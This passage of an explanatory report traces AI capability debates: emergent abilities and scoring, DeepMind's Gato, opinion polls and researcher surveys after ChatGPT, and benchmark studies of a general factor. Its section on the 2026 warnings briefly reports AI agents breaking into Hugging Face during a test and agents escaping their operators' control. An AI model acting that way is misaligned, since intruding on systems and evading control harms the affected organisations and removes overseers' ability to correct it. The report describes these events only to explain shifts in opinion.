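| Relative size of model | Chance of getting a digit right | Average digits right out of 10 | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
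|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 5.5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 75% | 7.5 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The last column stays near zero and then rises sharply, without any sudden change in the model. On a test of 100 sums, the two smallest models would probably get no more than two right, and a researcher might conclude that they cannot add. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump became a steady rise. With larger tests, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

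This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them unimportant. An accountant can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten. Likewise, if an attack on a computer network has ten steps and fails if any step fails, the victim's risk depends on the chance that all ten succeed, which is shown in the last column. An attacker who can notice a failed step and retry it will succeed more often than p¹⁰. Wei and colleagues had themselves found that the loss on several emergent tasks was already improving in models that still scored at chance. The two groups disagreed more about whether the jumps could have been predicted than about what the models did.

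Later results are mixed. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The same pattern appeared with partial-credit scores, so the scoring method can't be the whole explanation.

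Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a small model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than prompting does. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could sometimes predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This gives developers useful warning, but not much when they increase computing power by more than that between models.

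All these methods require someone to choose which ability to test first. A researcher who measured accuracy on single digits could have predicted the 60% in the table quite well from the first three models, but only if they had thought to test addition. Developers of a chess program know what to test, but developers of a general-purpose model have to guess which of its many possible abilities could be dangerous. For each one, they also need a measure that improves before a model can complete the whole task, because a score of zero on a difficult task is poor evidence that the next model will fail too.

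### Gato: games, robots and text in one network

GPT-3 handled only text. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes its training on 604 tasks with one set of weights.

Gato works much like a language model. The researchers turned every kind of data into one sequence of tokens. They cut images into small squares, gave each button press a number, and sorted continuous measurements, such as the angle of a robot's joint, into 1,024 bins. The network then learned to predict the next token, with only text and actions counting toward the loss. To play a game, Gato predicts an action, the game carries it out, and the new picture joins the sequence. A short recording of a task at the start of the sequence can show which task Gato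 should continue, like the examples in a few-shot prompt.

Gato learned nearly all its control skills by imitation. For most of the games and simulated robots, the researchers first trained a specialised agent through trial and error, then recorded its behaviour for Gato to copy. A single network therefore replaced hundreds of narrow ones, but the narrow ones had to be trained first.

On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway between random behavior and the expert it had copied. Using a real robot arm, it stacked unfamiliar shapes about half the time, roughly as often as an earlier network trained only for stacking. Its replies in conversation were often shallow or wrong. It had about 1.2 billion weights, fewer than GPT-2, because it had to run fast enough to control the robot in real time.

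Training on many tasks apparently didn't help Gato play Atari games. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. But the Atari network could use all its capacity for Atari, so the comparison doesn't show whether Gato's other tasks interfered with its Atari play or only used up capacity. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better.

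Reed and colleagues also held back four tasks from training and then fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations of each. Broad training helped with some of them, including balancing a simulated pole. On the Atari game Boxing, however, a network trained from random weights did better. They suspected that Atari images looked too different from the rest of the data for the earlier training to help. They had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a prompt alone, as GPT-3 sometimes could, but a demonstration took up too many tokens to fit in the prompt.

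Nando de Freitas, one of the project's senior researchers, was much more confident in public. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* quotes him as writing that "it's all about scale now". The article objects that a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training, and compares Gato to a gaming console.

*Gato's Generalisation*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, offers a more detailed criticism. Its author guessed that Gato mostly identifies which task it has been given and then uses what it learned separately for that task, so the tasks share little beyond ways of representing images and other inputs. Other critics pointed out that someone with a new task could just fine-tune the existing specialist model closest to it.

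Gato's defenders compared it with earlier research, in which training one network on several Atari games at once had often made it worse at each. Gato had learned hundreds of tasks without any special technique to stop them from interfering with each other. In the comments on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader expected a future of many separate AI services. Another considered Gato strong evidence for a single general system, because even such a small network had largely avoided the earlier problems.

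The defenders were right that one network could hold very different skills, which had been in doubt. But the experiments gave only patchy support for the stronger claim that learning one skill speeds up learning another. That claim matters more for the pace of progress because, if it is true, each new task reduces the data and computing power needed for the next. Otherwise, developers need separate data and computing power for each skill, as they did for each of AlphaZero's games.

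## 2022 to 2026: how public and expert opinion moved after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it descended from GPT-3, which had been able to do many kinds of work for more than two years, though few people outside the field had used it. ChatGPT was free and took requests in ordinary conversation, so anyone could ask it for a recipe and then for a computer program. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. Within months, the American public was more worried about AI, and several famous researchers had changed their minds about how soon machines might outthink people.

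### Concern in the United States and elsewhere

The longest comparable American series comes from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results since 2021:

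| Date | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 poll began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, when most Americans had not yet tried it, so it is nearly a second measurement of opinion before ChatGPT. In 2021 Pew prefaced the question with a short description of AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do. Pew later dropped the description, but this probably made little difference, because the first two results are very similar.

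Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has hardly moved since. Over the next three years, chatbots began handling images and speech, and companies began selling AI agents that could work for hours on their own. If the public had been responding to this growing breadth, concern would probably have kept rising. But the survey question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and very worried in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

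Concern about AI kept rising among young adults after 2023, while most of the rise among older people came in the first two years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 29% in 2022 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026.

The early jump in concern also occurred outside the United States. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 reported that 52% of people in a multi-country Ipsos poll said AI products made them nervous in 2023, 13 points more than in 2022. Since then, opinion abroad has been more favorable than in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, although anxiety rose too. People in different countries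 were using much the same models, so the differences in opinion must come largely from something other than the models.

### Jobs, misinformation and extinction

Pew asked in 2024 and 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, and among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

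Workers' concern about their own jobs has been much steadier. YouGov (2025) found that 35% of employed Americans were concerned in July 2023 that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay, and the figure was still 35% in June 2025. YouGov (2026) put it at 36% in April 2026, when 64% of all respondents expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs, which suggests that many people expect job losses without being concerned about their own job.

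More people worry about misinformation than about jobs. The share of Americans "very concerned" about misleading video and audio deepfakes rose from 58% in March 2025 to 63% that June, and was still 63% in April 2026, when another 18% were somewhat concerned. This series starts too late to show how ChatGPT changed opinion. Some of the worry also predates AI and extends beyond it, since 84% of respondents in a separate YouGov survey were concerned about the effect of technology in general on misinformation.

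YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked in April 2023 and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the late 2024 result.

| Date | Americans surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
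| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The smaller polls have margins of error of about four points, so the fall and the recovery are both probably real. AI systems became steadily more capable throughout, so this worry has not simply followed capability. The question's placement also changed. It was the last of three questions in April 2023, but in 2026 it came at the end of a long questionnaire about AI, after questions about weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

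Wording affects the results even more. When YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, 41% were still concerned. An October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults led to the headline that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity one day, but 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Some respondents evidently agreed with whatever statement the pollster gave them.

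People can also believe a catastrophe is likely without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's risks. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

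One of his reasons was how much GPT-4 knew for its size. He told MIT Technology Review that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. His other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. A thousand copies of a network can each study different data and then combine the changes to their weights, so every copy learns what the others learned. People pass on knowledge much more slowly, through speech and writing.

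Hinton therefore used breadth as evidence about how well the method learns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than any person could read. A learner that needs thousands of times more examples to learn hundreds of times more facts is not obviously using a better algorithm. The argument about copying doesn't depend on breadth and would apply equally to a network that only played Go.

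Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. He was struck by how well the new systems had mastered language, and saw no fundamental obstacle to adding the deliberate reasoning they lacked. His main fear was that someone would build a system with goals of its own that people could not control. Breadth had some part in his new timeline, because language gives a system access to many kinds of task, but the danger he described came from goals and autonomy.

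Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, came closest to giving the breadth of AI capability as his reason for changing his mind. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 replied with a date, and he called it clueless. A year later he said in a podcast interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that humanity might soon be left behind. He listed supposedly unreachable goals that machines had reached at an accelerating pace: chess, Go, translation, answering hard questions, and even writing poetry.

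These were different systems, so Hofstadter was partly generalizing from the whole field, as many people did after AlphaGo. He also gave a more specific reason, which was that he had believed thinking requires loops, in which a system's output feeds back into its own processing, and it disturbed him that networks that pass information only one way for each token could do so much. A prediction from his own theory had failed, which is a better reason to change his mind than surprise alone.

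### Two researchers who disagreed

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the same systems but did not accept the inference. He argued that language contains only a small part of human knowledge, so a system trained on text alone will never come close to human intelligence. He said a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a cat understands the physical world better than a chatbot does. In his view, language models lacked a model of the world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He also rejected "general intelligence" as a description of people because he considers human abilities quite specialised. He expected AI to surpass humans eventually, but saw no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate.

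Marcus, who had criticised the claims made for AlphaGo Zero, did not think GPT-4 showed that AGI was close, and he considered wide use poor evidence about progress. But in a March 2023 essay titled *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that a mediocre, unreliable system could still do great harm if millions of people used it, for instance by producing convincing falsehoods in bulk.

Neither man denied that a chatbot could attempt many tasks, but both thought a system could do all of these tasks passably by drawing on an enormous amount of text. On that view, success in ten written subjects is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten separate pieces.

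### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

The fullest case for treating breadth as evidence came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research described several months of tests on an early version of GPT-4, in subjects including mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. They concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of an AGI.

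The researchers invented new tasks and avoided standard exams where they could, because the exam answers might have been in the training data. They asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams. The version they tested had learned only from text, but it produced a recognisable animal with a horn, and the drawings improved as OpenAI continued to train the model.

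GPT-4 made mistakes in simple arithmetic and could not write a poem whose last sentence repeated the words of its first in reverse order. Bubeck and colleagues took these failures as a sign that the model could not plan ahead while producing one token at a time. They acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal.

Marcus objected that nobody outside the companies could check the results. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so readers could not tell how new the tasks were, and the public could not use the version Microsoft had tested. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told *The New York Times* that large companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity.

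*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gave a more informative criticism. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is the same. The model was partly guessing a likely sentence. A model that does well on one example of a task may therefore fail on an unusual example, so a list of tasks it has done once will overstate the breadth of its abilities.

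GPT-4's failures are now mostly of historical interest, but the criticisms of the method still apply to any company that chooses the demonstrations for its own model.

### The open letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on 22 March 2023 calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, Marcus and eventually more than 30,000 other people signed it. The letter explicitly gave breadth as a reason, describing AI systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and citing the Microsoft paper. It listed propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control of civilization as risks, but did not say which of them depended on breadth.

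In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no reasons, so people who feared engineered viruses and people who feared an uncontrollable AI could both sign it. That probably helped to attract signatures, but it also means that the list of signatories doesn't show whether broader AI capabilities had changed anyone's mind.

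### Four surveys of AI researchers

Famous people who change their minds attract more attention than those who don't. The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of a much larger group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It separately asks when machines will be able to do every occupation.

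*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round of the survey, Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the third. AI Impacts published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the fourth round's main figures.

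| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation by | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% (different question) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

AI Impacts fielded its 2016 survey only weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and its 2022 survey after GPT-3 and Gato. The forecast date for HLMI moved by only two years between those surveys, but by 12 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. A later analysis by AI Impacts puts the 2022 date at 2060, which makes the second shift 13 years. AI researchers had known since 2020 that one model could attempt many tasks, so they were responding to something that happened after ChatGPT.

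For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as writing a bestselling novel or folding laundry, the expected dates moved earlier by an average of only about one year. The expected date for machines that can do everything moved much further. Nearer dates have less room to move, but this shift was also larger as a proportion of the time remaining. Researchers may have become more confident that the same kind of system could cover the whole range of tasks. A general change of mood could also explain the difference, since it would affect a vague, distant forecast more than a specific one.

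These dates are less precise than they look. Under the literal definitions, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the occupations date should come no later than the HLMI date. In the latest survey, it comes 56 years later, and the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts also asks half of the respondents for the year that matches a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The second version consistently produces later dates.

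AI Impacts combines the responses by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2042 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, so the combined forecast is 2042, although neither researcher thinks the chance is close to 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

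For the 2016 extinction figure, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 the main question has been how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power. A respondent who expects everyone to survive could still give a high answer to this newer question. The 2023 median rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, even though that is only one way for the catastrophe to happen.

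The doubling of the main median from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 also overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. The spread of answers is more informative, with about half of respondents in the latest survey giving at least a 10% chance and about a quarter giving at least 25%.

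Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the 2023 survey. One concern is that people who care about AI risk are more likely to respond. AI Impacts compared response rates across groups of researchers and found most of them similar, but respondents and non-respondents within each group could still hold different opinions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that misunderstandings of the method have made it look less reliable than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the sample may also contain too many people who are optimistic about how far the field will get. The latest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

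More of these researchers worry about false information than about extinction. In the latest survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme reason for concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. They split almost evenly on which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster progress, 29% the current pace and 34% slower progress.

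In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five they considered most severe over the next five years were similarly mixed, and included weapons and cyberattacks, competition between developers, and false information. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but that could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much.

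### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A system counts as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

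The panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. The public is more worried than experts in many polls but expects slower progress, which fits poorly with the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from high expectations of it.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has a question that comes close to measuring expectations of broad AI capability. To count as "weakly general", a single system, rather than a set of separate programs, must pass a type of Turing test, answer questions that need common sense, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

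At the start of 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus was around 2040. It moved earlier in April, when Google announced its language model PaLM and OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2, and again in May, to about 2028, after Gato was announced. Gato played Atari games and held conversations with one set of weights, as the question required, so breadth is a plausible reason for the second shift. But the three announcements came within six weeks, and forecasters can see and copy one another's estimates.

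After GPT-4, the median forecast moved to around 2026. In July 2026 it stood at August 2028, about where it had been after Gato, despite four years of rapid progress. The forecast now depends partly on whether anyone will run those particular tests on one system, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A Greek report on Insider.gr, based on a Bloomberg article, says people who predict an AI catastrophe had been losing the argument for most of the previous two years. It says their return to public attention began with the Hugging Face incident and similar ones at other companies.

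In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Several others gave numbers, which *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects:

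| Researcher | Estimated chance of human extinction | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Within three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because people gave them in answer to different questions. Those people also either came forward or agreed to be interviewed. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews, including Irving's, for which the nonprofit Palisade Research approached current and former laboratory employees through its own contacts. Palisade says the group is not representative. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News'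 *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that these predictions are not detailed enough to disprove.

The stated reasons in 2026 were mostly the pace of progress and agents that had escaped their operators' control. The breadth of language models, which had seemed remarkable in 2023, was by then familiar. Some researchers even considered the question of generality settled. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already existed, under a definition that required the ability to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, while 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about the field, but it suggests that experts still disagree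 widely about how close current systems are to AGI.

### Did breadth cause the change?

In early 2023 millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, the press covered AI constantly, and new models arrived quickly. These were broader and better than earlier ones. Any of these changes could explain the jump in the Pew series.

GPT-3 already had broad capabilities in 2020, so breadth alone doesn't easily explain why opinion moved after ChatGPT. Most of the public didn't know about that breadth, and ChatGPT may have worried people by letting them discover it for themselves. In that case, the cause was partly access, and a very good chatbot for a single subject might have had some of the same effect.

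In April 2026, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, a rough test of whether the public sees AI as broadly capable. A majority thought AI was at least equal to people at only four of them: translation, software, weather prediction and content recommendations. The share was 27% for surgery and 20% for judging court cases. When asked about AI in ten years' time, majorities expected it to at least match people at only five. In the same sample, 45% were concerned about extinction and 64% expected fewer jobs, so a good deal of the worry must come from people who do not think AI is good at most things. However, many respondents were unsure, and people can also fear AI because companies use it for jobs it does badly.

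People who are more familiar with AI are not consistently more or less worried about it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024, while overall concern stayed level. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad, a much more favorable view than the general public's. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so the poll doesn't show that using AI reassures people. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

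There is little evidence on how press coverage affected public opinion. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found in late 2023 that 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs. The figures had hardly changed since a poll earlier that year, despite many news stories about extinction. Coverage may still have changed opinion before that earlier poll.

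Speed has somewhat better support as an explanation, because pollsters have asked about it directly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans said in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Majorities told Pew that it was advancing too quickly. None of these polls asked whether people were worried because one system could do so many things.

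Some of the shift among researchers began before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey in which 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The best systems in those years were mostly narrow, and GPT-3 did not exist yet.

A pollster could test the effect of breadth by giving respondents one of two descriptions. Half would read about a system that does one job as well as a skilled professional, and the other half about a system that does that job equally well and also does 20 others. Any difference in worry between the groups would be due to the described breadth. Without such an experiment, the most direct evidence is what people like Hofstadter have said changed their minds, though people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons.

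## 2023 to 2026: measuring whether AI abilities rise together

If LeCun and Marcus were right, a chatbot's success at ten written tasks is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Researchers can check part of this by giving many models the same tests. If the models that are best at mathematics are usually also best at law and programming, a few common causes probably explain most of the differences between models. If the ranking changes completely from test to test, developers probably have to improve each ability separately.

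In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single "general intelligence", or g. Many later studies have confirmed the pattern, but psychologists still disagree about whether g is one real ability or only a convenient summary. Since 2023, several groups have applied similar statistical methods to language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests.

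### How one number can summarise many tests

The correlation between two tests, r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the models' scores on one test rise in a straight line with their scores on the other. At 0, the scores show no straight-line trend.

To compare models across many tests, researchers look for a single number per model that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They first put the tests on one scale by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing by the test's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every test then has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K. The single number they use is the first principal component, the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights add up to 1.

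If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are equal, at 1/√K each. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1 + (K − 1)r, and its share of the total is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For four tests with r = 0.90, the share is 3.7 / 4, or 92.5%. With r = 0.43, it is 2.29 / 4, or about 57%. Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

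*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports average correlations among four tests of 0.90 in one period and 0.43 in another. The first component's share of the variance was 92% and 64%, respectively. The first share matches the formula. The second is higher than the 57% the formula gives because the correlations in that period were unequal, and the first component can give more weight to the tests that correlate more strongly with each other. When correlations are unequal, applying the formula to their average gives the minimum possible share.

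Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one, including measurement error. It can produce one factor or several. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. The two methods calculate their percentages differently, so small differences in these percentages between studies don't mean much.

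### One ability or several?

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension (33% of the variance), text prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%).

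Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (r = −0.50). This suggests that a change to a model can improve one ability and damage another. However, 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their main analysis fitted the data rather poorly. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks.

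Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The average correlation among 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the usual figures are 0.45 to 0.50 and 40% to 50%.

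Part of this difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which makes scores very reliable, and a model doesn't get tired. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and three tests of knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were almost the same test. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. A general factor alone did not describe the data well, so the researchers added a second factor for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only learned material.

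Two newer studies also found one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) reports that the first principal component explains 79% of the variance among leading models on 12 tests. Both studies used parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that are stronger than random numbers would produce, and both were left with one factor.

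A single number still leaves out much about a model's abilities. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but 77% of the table is empty because no company reports every test. Two numbers per model, combined with two per benchmark, reproduce the known scores fairly well. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that models with similar overall user ratings can have quite different strengths.

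### What the models have in common

Language models vary widely in size, and larger ones tend to be better at most things. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. He studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. When he controlled for the number of weights in each model, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

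So model size matters, but a moderate correlation remains without it. Size also accounted for only about 47% of the differences in the dominant factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis and let scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He takes this as a sign that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But using the curve without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably caused most of the split. When *One Capability or Many?* applied a similar curve to its own data, the single factor became stronger.

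Release dates are another reason test scores correlate. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate in a sample that covers several years, even if the abilities they measure are otherwise unrelated. Among 19 models with scores on the same five tests, Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each test. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance before he removed this trend and 77% afterward, so a model that did well for its release date on one test usually did so on the others.

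Two further causes are harder to remove. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and they know which benchmarks their customers will look at. A laboratory that works on all the famous tests at once will raise those scores together, but the shared rise is little evidence about abilities that nobody has tried to improve.

A general factor can also appear without a general ability behind it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests will correlate if each draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them. Careful reading and simple arithmetic, for example, help with both a physics exam and a tax problem. A model that has learned more of these skills will do better on both, although no single part of it is responsible.

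### Did the general factor weaken after 2024?

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a change over time. He divided the models into four periods and compared their scores on tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

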